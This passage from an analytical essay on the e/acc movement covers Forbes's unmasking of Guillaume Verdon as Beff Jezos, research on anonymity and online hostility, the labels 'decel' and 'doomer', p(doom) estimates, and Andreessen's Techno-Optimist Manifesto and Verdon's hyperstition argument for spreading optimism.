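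*Forbes* published its story on the evening of Friday 1 December. Verdon chose to confirm that he was Jezos because, he told Fridman, "they had me cornered", and because he wanted to get ahead of the story for his company's sake. The next day he posted, under his real name, a photograph of himself that The New Atlantis reproduces. Extropic, which had been operating in secret, announced its work and a first funding round of $14.1 million earlier than he had planned. *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023) noted that by the end of the month he was appearing on podcasts as himself.

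Verdon and his defenders said that *Forbes* had "doxxed" him. Fridman had thought the word meant publishing where someone lives, which can put them in physical danger. Verdon used it more broadly, for revealing any information a person wants to keep private. Solana complained that journalists quarrel over the definition to avoid the moral question, and he had a point, since the label matters little if the act was wrong. But the broad use evokes some of the alarm that is warranted only by the narrow one.

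Some of the strongest condemnation of the unmasking came from people who thought Verdon was badly wrong about AI, including Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read among effective altruists. In *Open Thread 305*, Alexander said that he disagreed with Jezos on the issues but that "doxxing isn't acceptable", and he blocked Baker-White in sympathy. Alexander was not a neutral judge of journalists who name bloggers. *Statement on New York Times Article* explains that he had blogged since college under his first and middle names, leaving off his surname to stay anonymous. He later had his own dispute with the *New York Times* over being named.

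### Whether the public needed the name

A defender of *Forbes* could argue that the public had a legitimate interest in knowing who Jezos was, because he influenced powerful people, ran a company in the field he argued about, and advocated an extreme position.

The influence was real, though hard to measure. According to The New Atlantis, e/acc had caught the attention not only of Andreessen and Tan but also of founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom and Jim O'Neill, a former US official. Solana objected that Jezos himself had hardly any power. Verdon asked where the line was, if someone could lose their privacy for having 50,000 followers.

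Any threshold would be arbitrary, and this is a fairly low one. But Solana's portrayal of Verdon as a harmless hobbyist does not fit well with Verdon's own claim that executives at AI companies worried about what his community thought of them. A better objection is that Andreessen and Tan were already public figures who could answer for what they endorsed. Solana suspected that they were the article's real targets, and if so, *Forbes* could have written about them without identifying Verdon.

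Verdon's company provides a stronger argument. Extropic was designing computer hardware for AI while Verdon was campaigning against rules on AI, including one he feared would make people register their processors with the government. He told Fridman that he wrote the principles around the time he founded the company, and told Manifold that he wrote them in his last two weeks of holiday before the work began. Readers who thought Jezos was a disinterested philosopher of progress could not take this into account.

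Verdon could have disclosed the interest without giving his name, perhaps with a line in his profile saying that he ran an AI hardware company. *Forbes* could have reported the same fact without naming him. When discussing bots with Fridman, Verdon suggested a similar arrangement, in which a platform would certify that an account belonged to a human without revealing who it was. But readers cannot check what an unnamed founder says about his business. A precise disclosure might also have identified Verdon, since few start-ups do this kind of work.

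Solana quotes Baker-White as calling Jezos's ideas "extreme" and saying that he wanted growth "at the expense of nearly anything else". Critics could answer those ideas without knowing his name, because the principles were online for anyone to read. If extreme views were enough to justify naming someone, editors would decide who loses their privacy for their opinions, and dissidents would have the most to fear. A defender could say that extreme views matter more when the person holding them is in a position to act on them. That is reasonable, but that argument again depends on his influence and his company.

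So the case for unmasking Jezos rests mostly on his business interest. That interest seems to justify telling readers that he ran an AI company, but it is a much weaker reason to publish his name. Verdon predicted that powerful people would now know where to apply pressure to silence him. There is little sign of this, as he went straight on to podcasts and was still giving long interviews in 2026. The objection to unmasking is stronger for an engineer with a mortgage and a nervous employer, who might have fared much worse than Verdon did.

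### Whether pseudonyms make people crueller

Many people believe that hiding their names online makes people nastier. Psychologists call the general loosening of restraint online "disinhibition", and it has at least two plausible causes. People may behave worse because nobody can punish them, in which case a pseudonym should matter a great deal. Or they may behave worse because they cannot see the face of the person they are insulting. This second cause affects anyone who writes to a stranger online, including people who use their full name and photograph.

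*Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) tested the belief on 532,197 comments, posted over three years to 1,612 online petitions on a major platform for public affairs. It examined "firestorms", sudden waves of outrage against a company, politician or other public target, and found that commenters who gave their names were more aggressive than anonymous ones. The difference was larger when commenters stood to gain personally by joining in, and when they cared about the cause for its own sake.

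Their explanation is that people in a firestorm believe they are enforcing a social norm. Someone who thinks a politician has done wrong, and that decent people should say so, has no reason to be ashamed of shouting. Signing the comment can even help, because it shows that the writer means it and earns the approval of others who agree. Rost and Stahel (2022), in *Hostile-emotional excess of zeal in public social media*, applied the same theory to a firestorm against a single organisation, examining how commenters' descriptions of its perceived wrongdoing related to their hostility. That study is about moral anger and does not retest the effect of using a real name.

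The 2016 result is good evidence against the idea that anonymity is the main source of online aggression. It is weaker evidence about how a particular person would behave if they started using their real name. If commenters can choose whether to give their names, the angriest may be the most willing to do so, in which case anger leads people to use their names. The study also compares named people with anonymous ones, and a lasting pseudonym has some features of each. Verdon, posting as Jezos, could lose his followers' respect much as a named person could, but the pseudonym protected his job until December 2023.

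Norm enforcement fits e/acc rather well. Supporters who call someone an enemy of progress usually think they are defending something valuable, and their friends applaud. If Rost and colleagues' theory is right, these supporters would feel little need to hide their identities.

### The account before and after

Jezos kept insulting his opponents after he was unmasked in December 2023, which suggests that the pseudonym was not the main cause of his combativeness. As Jezos he had called them authoritarians and hall monitors. When he spoke to Fridman under his own name a few weeks after the unmasking, he was courteous and willing to explain himself, and he conceded that effective altruists were right to try to do good from first principles. But he also spoke of a "decel mind virus complex", and said that more neurotic people imagine disasters all day and mistake this for unbiased forecasting.

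That same month he was less courteous to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, refusing to debate him and accusing him of a cryptocurrency grift. He had told Fridman that the movement was now big enough for serious debates, and that Twitter was a poor place to have them because it rewarded polarisation.

Verdon went on using both names. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, Lonsdale introduced him by his legal name and gave the Jezos account in brackets. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a16z's hosts introduced him only as Guillaume Verdon, founder and chief executive of Extropic. He debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in that episode on whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. On Manifold, Hsu introduced him as Beff Jezos and said that he never thought of him as anything else.

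The Manifold interview took place in Berkeley, at a conference that attracts many people who worry about AI. Hsu asked what Verdon would say to someone at a party who feared that AI would kill everyone. Verdon said he would ask "if they have an anxiety disorder", then took it back with a "no, no". Hsu said most of them did have one, and Verdon agreed. Verdon used to make the same half-joking insult as Jezos, and he was now making it in person, on camera, two and a half years after his name became public. Later in the conversation, he described pessimism about AI as a mind virus and compared some of the people behind the safety movement to parasites.

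He also said he had come to talk to his opponents and wanted them to challenge him. John Greer, one of the documentary's makers, remarked that people who argue constantly online can be quite polite in person, and Verdon agreed. He described himself as a "warm Canadian" who could often win people over by talking to them. Greer mentioned that someone at the conference had been dismayed that the film-makers would give Verdon a platform. Now that people know Verdon's face, the account's reputation affects how they respond to him in person.

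Verdon attributed the contrast to the format of his posts, not to the name he was using. He admitted that his posts might sound too populist, but said that a careful post takes a long time and few people read it, whereas he could publish a hundred short ones in a day. He said of the combative style that "you can't argue against the results". He naturally prefers to think of his rudeness as a tactic, but his behaviour supports this explanation, because he was milder in long conversations and harsher in short posts under either name.

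Verdon is only one case, and the comparison is uneven because much of what survives from before his unmasking is short written text, while much of what came after is recorded talk. Counting the insults in his posts from the year before and the year after would be a much better test. He may also have developed a combative manner under the pseudonym and then kept it. By December 2023 he had thousands of followers who liked Beff Jezos, and a suddenly mild Verdon would have disappointed them.

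Even so, the pseudonym seems to have helped start the style more than sustain it. It let a Google employee say things he would not have said under his own name, and let him hide behind a cartoon while the movement was small. He lost his anonymity once he had an audience, but his style stayed the same. Andreessen never used a pseudonym, even for a manifesto that included a list of enemies.

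## The words "decel" and "doomer"

E/acc supporters usually call their opponents "decels" or "doomers". "Decel" is short for "decelerationist", someone who wants to slow technology down. "Doomer" is a usually dismissive word for someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe. People often treat the two as synonyms, but a person can be one without being the other. Someone could want slower AI only to protect jobs, without expecting a catastrophe. Someone else could think a catastrophe likely but see no point in slowing down, perhaps because rival countries would carry on.

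### Where "doomer" came from

"Doomer" is much older than e/acc. In the 2000s it meant someone who believed the world would soon run short of oil and that economic collapse and famine would follow. The word was already dismissive. Wiktionary's entry for *doomer* quotes the environmental writer David Holmgren, who noted in 2009 that people who gave such warnings kept "being labeled Malthusian or just 'doomer'".

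In September 2018 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a cartoon that turned the existing word "doomer" into a character, a 23-year-old who, according to Know Your Meme, was very depressed, drank heavily and had "no hope of career advancement". People soon also applied the word to those who thought it was too late to prevent a climate catastrophe, some of whom called themselves doomers.

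The cartoon doomer has given up, so he bears little resemblance to most people who campaign about AI, who presumably think that signing an open letter or drafting a law might help. But the word still evokes a gloomy, reclusive young man, and Verdon's joke about anxiety disorders draws on much the same image.

### "Decel" and the echo of "incel"

The word "decelerationist" was in print by 2014. The dictionary entry *decelerationist* quotes Jason Adams's book on the Occupy protests, in which decelerationists hope to slow economic life through local democracy. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, written by the e/acc founders, does not use the short form "decel". Its nearest phrase is "proponents of deceleration". "Decel" was appearing in headlines by October 2023, and Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) listed it the following July.

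Some readers hear "incel" in "decel". "Incel", short for "involuntary celibate", refers to men who are bitter about failing to find a sexual partner, and to an online subculture notorious for its hatred of women. If the resemblance is deliberate, "decel" is a harsher insult than it first appears.

The simple explanation is that people shortened "decelerationist" to its first two syllables. They would have done so even if "incel" didn't exist, and Cambridge Dictionary doesn't mention "incel" in connection with "decel".

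However, "-cel" was fashionable on tech Twitter just before e/acc began. In February 2022 Andreessen posted about "wordcels", people who are good with words and, by implication, little else. Vice's *OK, WTF Are Wordcels and Shape Rotators?* explained that the suffix came from "incel" and marked someone as "a stifled loser", even where sex had nothing to do with it. According to Know Your Meme's *Wordcel / Shape Rotator / Mathcel*, the suffix suggests frustration at being denied something a person feels they deserve. Many of the people who took up "decel" had therefore just learned to hear "-cel" as an insult.

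"Safetycel" is better evidence of a link to "incel". Santiago Cortés listed it beside "decels" in December 2023, as a word for people who want safety to come first. It isn't short for a longer word. Whoever coined it added "-cel" to "safety", either borrowing from "incel" or hearing "decel" as a related word. "Decel" probably began as an ordinary abbreviation, and the echo of "incel" made it more fun to use. None of this shows what the first person to type "decel" meant by it.

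### Description and contempt

*Enregisterment and AI-Conditioned Pejoratives* (Mütt, 2026), a thesis on AI-related insults, draws on philosophers who hold that pejoratives are "thick" terms, meaning that they describe and evaluate at the same time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* gives "cruel" as a standard example of a thick term, since calling people cruel both reports how they behave and condemns them for it.

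"Decel" also combines a description with contempt. It describes someone who wants technology to advance more slowly, and implies that they want this because they are timid or backward. Cambridge Dictionary gives only the description, defining a decel as someone who believes that new technologies are developing so fast that they will probably cause very serious problems, and that people should deliberately slow them down. A supporter of the pause letter could agree that they fit this definition and still object to being called a decel.

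Neither word is a slur in the usual sense. Mütt's working definition of a slur is a socially prohibited expression of contempt for people because they belong to a recognised group. "Doomer" is hardly prohibited, since The Atlantic used it in a headline (Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, 2025) and US officials now use it in public. People can also leave the group by changing their minds. In *Inflammatory Language*, the philosopher Ernest Lepore uses a wider definition that includes words that denigrate people for their ideology. "Decel" might qualify on that definition, but so would "commie", and the more widely the term "slur" is applied, the less it conveys about what makes racial slurs so bad.

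Ordinary political labels differ from "decel" and "doomer" because people accept them, even though some began as insults ("Tory" once meant an Irish outlaw). "Doomer" has become a little more accepted. Writing in Prospect in January 2024, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman referred to "the AI doomers and the accelerationists" and granted that both were sincere. An essay for the Social Science Research Council uses "doomers" as the opposite of "optimists". "Decel" has gained less acceptance, and writers outside e/acc still tend to put it in quotation marks or explain whose word it is.

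### How far "decel" stretched

In its narrowest use, "decel" means someone who wants to slow AI in particular. A TechCrunch writer applied "decels" to Musk and others who had signed the pause letter, in a passage from 20 November 2023 that Cambridge Dictionary quotes. The writer added that they were "still in favor of building new AI tech" and only wanted more care.

Effective altruists were a target before the word "decel" was in use. In July 2022 the founders complained of "anti-AGI factions of EA", which limited the charge to some effective altruists. By December 2023 Verdon was talking about a "decel mind virus complex" in the same interview as his remarks on effective altruists, a phrase that makes it much harder to tell who is excluded.

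That month Santiago Cortés explained "decels" as "de-accelerationists/de-growthers". Degrowth is the view that rich countries should deliberately produce and consume less, mainly to protect the environment. Its supporters don't need to have an opinion about whether AI will escape human control, but Lonsdale also groups them with doomers, presenting e/acc as a counterforce to "the degrowth and doomer movements".

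In the Winter 2024 issue of The New Atlantis, Asparouhova extended "decel" to people inside the tech industry. "If decels had a face in tech," she wrote, it would be employees of the biggest companies, a "defanged, corporatized version" of the old hackers. This is a little awkward for e/acc, because many of its early participants, including Verdon, were such employees.

Government was an obvious next target for the word "decel". Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in August 2026 that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as slowing technology. On that view, every regulator is a decel. The plainest use of the word for someone in government, however, came from critics of the accelerationists, in a 2025 404 Media headline that called Donald Trump a "Decel President".

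One of the earliest uses of "decel" is also the broadest. Noahpinion's *Don't be a decel*, an October 2023 post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, calls the word "derogatory slang" and applies it to opponents of vaccines and solar power, the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s, and much of the public's unease about AI. By that autumn, some people were already using the word more broadly than others, so its meaning did not widen in neat stages from AI to other subjects.

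Noahpinion concedes that most decels wouldn't think of themselves that way, but says their attitudes "end up working in that direction". This judges people by what their behaviour leads to rather than by what they want. Sam Altman once posted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, apparently by getting people interested in it. If Altman meant it and was right, even Yudkowsky is an accelerationist by this standard. In October 2023, the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein, whom Mollman quotes, made the opposite point about the accelerationists. He called their politics "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice", because their contempt for so much of society would turn people against growth.

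### Five people and two labels

Both words fit Amodei awkwardly, because he builds some of the most advanced AI and also warns about it. In July 2025 he said on a podcast, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer". Fortune (2025) reports that he connected both his hopes for AI and his warnings to his father's death. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* says that some critics see him as a "doomer" who wants to slow AI and shut out competitors. The same profile reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, which seems inconsistent with trying to hold AI back. His critics do have some basis for their view, though, because in August 2026 he wrote that Anthropic, itself a frontier AI company, tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies".

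Neither "decel" nor "doomer" fits AI sceptics. In *AI Doomer Doublethink*, Internet of Bugs separates "the Skeptics like me" from doomers, accelerationists and cheerleaders. The sceptics complain that AI is doing harm now, often because it works badly, as when a chatbot invents court cases or a camera misidentifies a face.

Vitalik Buterin is close to a fifth type, someone who wants many people to have powerful technology but worries about what some of them will do with it. He calls his position "d/acc", for defensive (or decentralised) accelerationism. A 2026 LessWrong post, *The slow death of the accelerationist*, describes his debate with Verdon as e/acc against d/acc.

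Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* treats Yudkowsky, one of the people who want bans or tests, as a leading doomer. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology critic Molly White says that e/acc supporters dismiss people who point out risks as "doomers" or "decels". The table uses Cambridge Dictionary's definition of "decel" and defines a doomer as someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe.

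| Person | Is this a decel? | Is this a doomer? | What people have called them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a global ban on the most advanced AI | Yes | Usually, though fear for jobs could also lead someone to want a ban | "Doomer" for Yudkowsky (Techdirt); "decel" even for people who asked only for a six-month pause |
| Wants testing before release | Only if the aim is to slow progress | Not necessarily, since tests can also look for bias or fraud | Either word, on White's account of how e/acc treats people who raise risks |
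| Builds frontier AI and warns about it | Partly, if they back rules that would slow the leading companies | Yes, if they think catastrophe is reasonably likely | "Doomer" for Amodei, who rejects it |
| Doubts that AI is powerful | No | No | "Decel", if one follows Noahpinion in counting most opposition to AI |
| Backs open models but fears misuse | No, unless they also want progress to slow | Depends how much damage they expect | Buterin uses a label of his own, "d/acc" |

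Only the first person clearly fits "decel", and that person might not be a doomer. The labels misdescribe the sceptic most, because calling a sceptic a doomer gets the sceptic's view backwards.

### P(doom)

People who work on AI safety sometimes ask each other at parties, "What's your p(doom)?" A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. At a dinner in Berkeley in November 2023, the researcher Katja Grace would say only that hers was between 10% and 90%. One of her guests put his well above 80%. Yudkowsky's is about 99%.

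These numbers are less comparable than they look. "Doom" can mean that everybody dies, or that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Some people also estimate the overall chance of a catastrophe, while others estimate the chance of one if somebody builds AI that is smarter than humans. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds such a system, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do. Her overall p(doom) is 20%. If Ben agrees with her on both estimates but reports only the second, he will give a p(doom) of 40% and seem more worried than she is.

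Safety researchers use the term "p(doom)" themselves, which helps anyone defending the word "doomer", since the researchers can hardly complain that outsiders brought in the apocalyptic vocabulary. But everyone who has thought about the question has a p(doom), including Verdon, even if his is tiny. A p(doom) is a matter of degree, whereas "doomer" needs a cut-off, and nobody has agreed on one. Grace considers even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptably high. Someone who agrees, and who puts the risk at 10%, still thinks that things will probably turn out fine, so "doomer" is an odd label for them.

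### Whether the labels poison the debate

Critics of the labels "decel" and "doomer" object that they let people answer a claim by classifying whoever made it. Suppose a researcher warns that a new model might help someone make a dangerous virus, and says its developer should check. The reply "typical doomer" describes the researcher but doesn't address whether the model can help make a virus. That depends on the model, and the answer would be the same if the warning had come from Beff Jezos.

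The labels can also misstate what their targets believe. In *e/acc towards what?*, todepond objects that people called decels may want much more progress and simply disagree "on what we should accelerate towards". The word "decel" assumes that technology can move in only one direction, so the only question is how fast. Buterin's d/acc also rejects this assumption, and the P2P Foundation's *Defensive Accelerationism* introduces d/acc with nearly the same question about direction.

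One defense of these words is that some people do expect disaster and want to slow AI down, and others need a name for them. Some of these people have money and the attention of governments. "People who believe that advanced AI poses a substantial risk of catastrophe" is accurate but too long for regular use. Mütt points out that pejoratives can be useful because they pack a description and a diagnosis into one word. Techdirt, which is not sympathetic to e/acc, uses "doomers" in arguing that alarm about AI is a career and a source of income for some campaigners.

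Financial interests can be a fair subject. If Extropic's business gave readers a reason to be careful with Verdon's views on regulation, then a campaigner's salary gives them a reason to be careful too. But a financial interest affects how far to trust someone's word, not whether an argument that readers can check for themselves is sound. Accusations about money are also easy to overdo. When a project called PLZDONTKILLUS offered a free month-long residency to people who wanted to make videos about AI's dangers, Andreessen described the core of "AI doomerism" as "a Berkeley lifestyle grift", and Verdon responded by calling the project "evil". Clarke quotes both remarks in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*. Neither helps readers judge whether the videos were wrong.

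The reply therefore works for "doomer" when a writer uses the word as shorthand for a known view and then argues with that view, as Zuckerman could. It is much weaker for "decel", which doesn't name an outlook. The word covers Musk, anti-vaccine activists and middle managers at Google, who have little in common except that they have annoyed someone in favour of technology.

### The insults used against e/acc

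E/acc supporters had an advantage because they had chosen their own name. Vice noticed the same thing about the earlier quarrel between "wordcels" and "shape rotators". It asked why the mathematical types weren't called "mathcels", and concluded that they had won something just by naming the other side. Critics of e/acc never found a noun as catchy as "decel" and mostly used harsher adjectives instead.

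"Omnicidal" means willing to kill everyone. Critics usually infer this from a person's support for fast AI development, as Zvi Mowshowitz did with Jezos, but the inference holds only if that person expects such development to be fatal. Someone who wants to eat a mushroom without knowing it is poisonous does not want to be poisoned. Mowshowitz thought Jezos did expect fast AI development to be fatal, but a commenter under his post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* called such charges "smears". "Reckless" would be the fairer accusation, since people can be reckless without wanting or expecting the harm they cause.

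Andreessen makes the same mistake in the other direction. White reports that Andreessen, in his manifesto, treats people who want guardrails on AI as no better than murderers, because they would delay technology that could save lives. He believes that delay will kill people, but those he accuses either do not believe this or think that haste would kill more.

Clarke's case for "psychopathic" is more careful than his title. He argues that powerful inventions have always killed people, and that even nuclear weapons, which overall turned out better than many feared, destroyed two cities. He concludes that AI will cause many deaths even if it goes well. In his view, accelerationists "must know it" and implicitly approve of these deaths by cheering AI on without much thought for the victims. He is explaining why the movement gives the public a bad feeling, and says he would still choose accelerationists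 over doomers every time.

Psychopathy is a stronger charge than Clarke's argument supports. It involves personality traits such as a lack of empathy and remorse, and nobody can diagnose it from a person's opinion about AI policy. Accepting some foreseeable deaths for the sake of a larger benefit is also quite normal, as everyone who supports having motorways does it. Clarke does show that accelerationists often talk as if there were no deaths to weigh, which is a fault in their manner and possibly in their reasoning. One reader, who commented that "the philosophy itself is psychopathic," dropped even Clarke's qualifications.

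In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, one critic reports that e/acc supporters answer objections by saying it is pointless to fight the universe, then calls the Jezos version of the philosophy "weak and cowardly and definitely not masculine". Todepond, after objecting to "decel", calls the e/acc tag "a gang sign" that "tech bros" use to feel young, and compares joining e/acc to joining the incels. The forum critic also uses "anti-human", which is the best supported of these insults, given the founders' statements about biological life. But having no special allegiance to humans is different from being against them. "Indifferent to whether intelligence stays human" would describe the founders better, though not Garry Tan.

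## Optimism as a style and as an argument

E/acc supporters called other people doomers and themselves optimists. Verdon wanted to spread an "optimism virus", and Tan put "technological optimism" at the core of the movement. Neither man said which sort of optimism he meant, and the word has at least three meanings.

### A forecast, a resolve and a mood

Optimism can be a forecast that things will go well, as when a surgeon tells a patient that nearly everyone recovers from the operation. It can also be a resolve to make things go well, which doesn't depend on a good forecast. Someone may think the family business will probably fail and still work every weekend to save it. Or it can be a mood, which people convey through pictures, music and tone. A forecast can turn out to be false, and we can fairly expect people with a resolve to have some sort of plan, but people don't ask for evidence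 to support a mood.

In an e/acc post quoted by The New Atlantis, an anonymous writer tells readers to "just build", whether a family, a spaceship or a better energy policy. The writer adds "Do something hard" and ends with "Existence will take care of the rest." Most of this expresses resolve, but the last sentence is a sweeping forecast, made so cheerfully that few readers would ask why it should be true.

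On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon openly forecast that, according to the laws of physics, the future would be "better and grander statistically". About forty minutes later, Fridman asked for his p(doom). Verdon refused because he thought the world was too chaotic for anyone to estimate such things, and said that people who could would be very rich from trading shares.

These two answers do not quite contradict each other. A physicist can predict that a gas will spread through a room without predicting where any one molecule will go, and Verdon might say that he predicts only civilisation's general direction. But his physics, if it works at all, supports only a prediction of growth and greater use of energy, and he adds "better" himself. He also says that nobody can estimate particular outcomes, and whether AI kills people is one of these, so his uncertainty is as much a reason to doubt confident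 optimism about AI as to doubt confident predictions of doom.

Asparouhova borrows a related distinction from the investor Peter Thiel. A definite optimist pictures a better future and works on a plan to reach it, while an indefinite optimist expects the future to be better without knowing how. She thinks e/acc supporters lean towards the definite kind, but concedes that e/acc "may not offer the roadmap that definite optimists need". Typical posts fit that concession, since they express a mood and a general resolve and rely on a forecast that the writer seldom defends.

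### Space, energy and a nightclub

Much of the imagery comes from space and energy. Supporters talk about climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use. A Type I civilisation, which humanity has not yet become, uses as much energy as reaches Earth from the Sun. A Type II civilisation uses the Sun's whole output, and a Type III civilisation uses roughly a galaxy's. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he prefers energy to happiness as a measure of progress because it is physical and hard to game. Energy use also gives supporters one number that should always go up. However, a civilisation could climb the scale by using energy on things that benefit nobody.

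Dodds reports in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that some supporters give the energy theme a religious form, sometimes speaking of a "thermodynamic god". Verdon treated this as a joke when talking to Fridman, and pointed out that there were no robes or ceremonies. Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer who organised an e/acc gathering for about 65 people, sounded more serious when he told Dodds that AI builders were carrying out the "thermodynamic will of the universe". The investor Nick Davidov, another supporter, said he was interested in problems "here and now".

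The movement's usual call to action is "Keep building." Verdon told Fridman that building doesn't have to mean technology, although his main example was a company. He prefers companies to non-profits and political campaigns because a profitable company can keep going without donations. He told people who felt helpless, "Here's permission," because he wanted to persuade them that they could change the world.

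This imagery celebrates founders. Mollman reports that Verdon praised Musk for trying to reach Mars and Bezos for wanting to build O'Neill cylinders, huge space habitats with artificial gravity. He declared himself "for billionaires" and compared their wealth to "proof-of-stake voting", in which people who hold more of a cryptocurrency have more say in running it. In his view, billionaires have shown that they invest money well, whereas politicians win elections by speaking well on television. This argument is much stronger for somebody who built a useful company in a competitive market than for an heir or a monopolist, and Verdon himself dislikes monopolies.

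Supporters also met in person. In *The Automation Race*, Roose describes a party called "Keep AI Open", which filled a three-storey San Francisco nightclub in November 2023. A mostly young, mostly male crowd danced beneath screens of anime. One banner read "Accelerate or Die", and a sign showed a neural network with the words "Come and Take It", an old Texan battle slogan now popular with gun owners. Grimes was the DJ, though she evidently did not share the movement's optimism. According to Stereogum, she told the crowd that she disagreed with "the sentiment of this party" and that people needed to find safer ways to handle AI. Dodds reports that she said she wanted to play in "enemy territory" to encourage healthy discussion.

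Verdon also uses optimism to motivate himself. He told Fridman that he needs "unreal levels of excitement" when he is trying to invent something, and that he learned to work himself up this way from powerlifting, where a half-hearted attempt at 500 pounds can crush you. He said that part of the Beff Jezos character was that he was hyping himself up, and "then I just tweet about it". At least some of his grandest posts may therefore have begun as pep talks to himself, which would make them poor evidence of what he would predict when calm.

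### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen (2023) published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on his firm's website on 16 October 2023. It combines the forecast, the resolve and the mood at far greater length than a tweet allows. Fortune (2023) found its style more notable than its substance, and imagined Milton "brooding with tech bros in a Napa vineyard stoned on acid".

"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" begins rather angrily for a work of optimism. "We are being lied to," Andreessen writes, and he lists the lies, including the claims that technology takes our jobs, ruins the environment and corrupts our children. He introduces them with "We are told" and doesn't say who is lying, so readers can blame people they already dislike. Then he announces, "I am here to bring the good news," in the language of a Christian preacher.

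The religious tone continues with "We believe", which appears more than a hundred times, as in a creed. Andreessen uses the phrase to introduce different kinds of statement. "We believe in adventure" expresses a taste, and his belief that "rich is better than poor" is close to a truism. But he also believes that technology "drives wages up, not down", which economists can test, and that more technology can solve any material problem, which nobody could establish. Readers who have got used to agreeing may accept these claims without checking them.

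He does give some arguments. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, with the rest going to society, and ends that passage with "QED". If the estimate is right, it is a good reason to favor innovation in general. But it is an average over past inventions, so it cannot show whether a particular new one is safe.

In his manifesto, Andreessen urges readers to drive intelligence and energy "both to infinity", and shortly afterwards denies that he is a utopian. He also denies that his philosophy is political. Meyer disputes both denials in the title of *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (2023). Andreessen's practical goals include raising everyone's energy use to the rich world's level and then multiplying it by a thousand, and he thinks the world's population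 could easily pass 50 billion.

The tone is often warlike. "We are not victims, we are conquerors," Andreessen writes, and he calls technology a "violent assault on the forces of the unknown". He says he is paraphrasing "a manifesto of a different time and place" but doesn't name it there. It is the Futurist manifesto of 1909 by the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who wrote "poetry" where Andreessen has "technology". Marinetti later helped write the founding manifesto of Italian fascism. The borrowing suggests that Andreessen wanted optimism to sound like fighting, though it doesn't make him a fascist.

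Andreessen gives a long section to "The Enemy". He first says that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". Some of them, such as corruption and cartels, have almost no defenders. He groups these with "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "existential risk", and he calls these last four names for a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation. This grouping may lead readers who hate cartels to oppose ethicists as well. "Trust and safety" is also the usual name for the department that removes scams and abuse from websites, so its staff could reasonably suspect that he meant them.

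Andreessen eventually turns from the bad ideas to the people who hold them, who he writes are suffering from "ressentiment", Nietzsche's term for bitterness disguised as morality. He offers to help them out of their "self-imposed labyrinth of pain" and tells them that "The water is warm". The invitation is friendly, but accepting it means agreeing that one's objections were a symptom of ressentiment. The columnist Ezra Klein, quoted at length in New Savanna's *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism* (2023), thought that Andreessen had begun to write, and even to think, in the "house style" of X.

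The manifesto closes with a list of more than fifty "patron saints", whose work Andreessen recommends "In lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first because the list is alphabetical by first name and the @ sign comes before A, but their inclusion still places two pseudonymous posters alongside thinkers as eminent as Adam Smith. The list gives Andreessen's claims prestige without much support, since readers cannot tell which saint supports which claim. It includes John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel, and Bertrand Russell, who spent much of his old age warning that nuclear weapons might wipe out humanity.

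### The hyperstition argument

Verdon had an argument for spreading optimism as well as a taste for it. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that around the start of 2022 he saw pessimism about the future spreading online because algorithms amplified it. He thought this dangerous because pessimism is "hyperstitious". A hyperstition is a belief or story that makes itself more likely to come true by being believed, and the word comes from Nick Land's circle. Set out in steps, the argument is:

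1. If people believe that the future will be good, and that they can help to make it so, a good future becomes more likely.
2. If people believe in doom, doom becomes more likely.
3. People ought to make a good future more likely and doom less likely.
4. So people ought to spread optimism, and those who spread fear do harm.

Verdon stated the first two steps almost in those words. He left out the third, which hardly anyone would deny. He came close to stating the conclusion when he spoke of his "responsibility" to start an optimistic movement. He later called fear "the civilization killer".

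The first step is plausible, since engineers seldom try to build what they think is impossible. But it depends heavily on people believing they can make a difference. Someone who thinks everything will turn out well anyway has no reason to make an effort. The resolve to act matters more than the optimistic forecast, which on its own might even make people lazy.

In Lonsdale's version of the argument about fiction, societies work towards the stories they tell, inspiring science fiction came before the space and digital ages, and people soured on technology as the genre turned dystopian. Writers may instead have turned gloomy because their readers already had. Lonsdale's dates are also loose. He places the inspiring period fifty years ago, in the early 1970s. By then, astronauts had already walked on the Moon and cinemas were showing *Soylent Green*, a film about a starving, overcrowded New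 York.

The second step of Verdon's argument is the weak one, because it treats two kinds of warning about doom alike. Telling people "we are doomed whatever we do" may well discourage them from trying, but telling them "we are doomed unless we do something" is a way of asking them to try, and ought to have the opposite effect.

### A bank run and a dam

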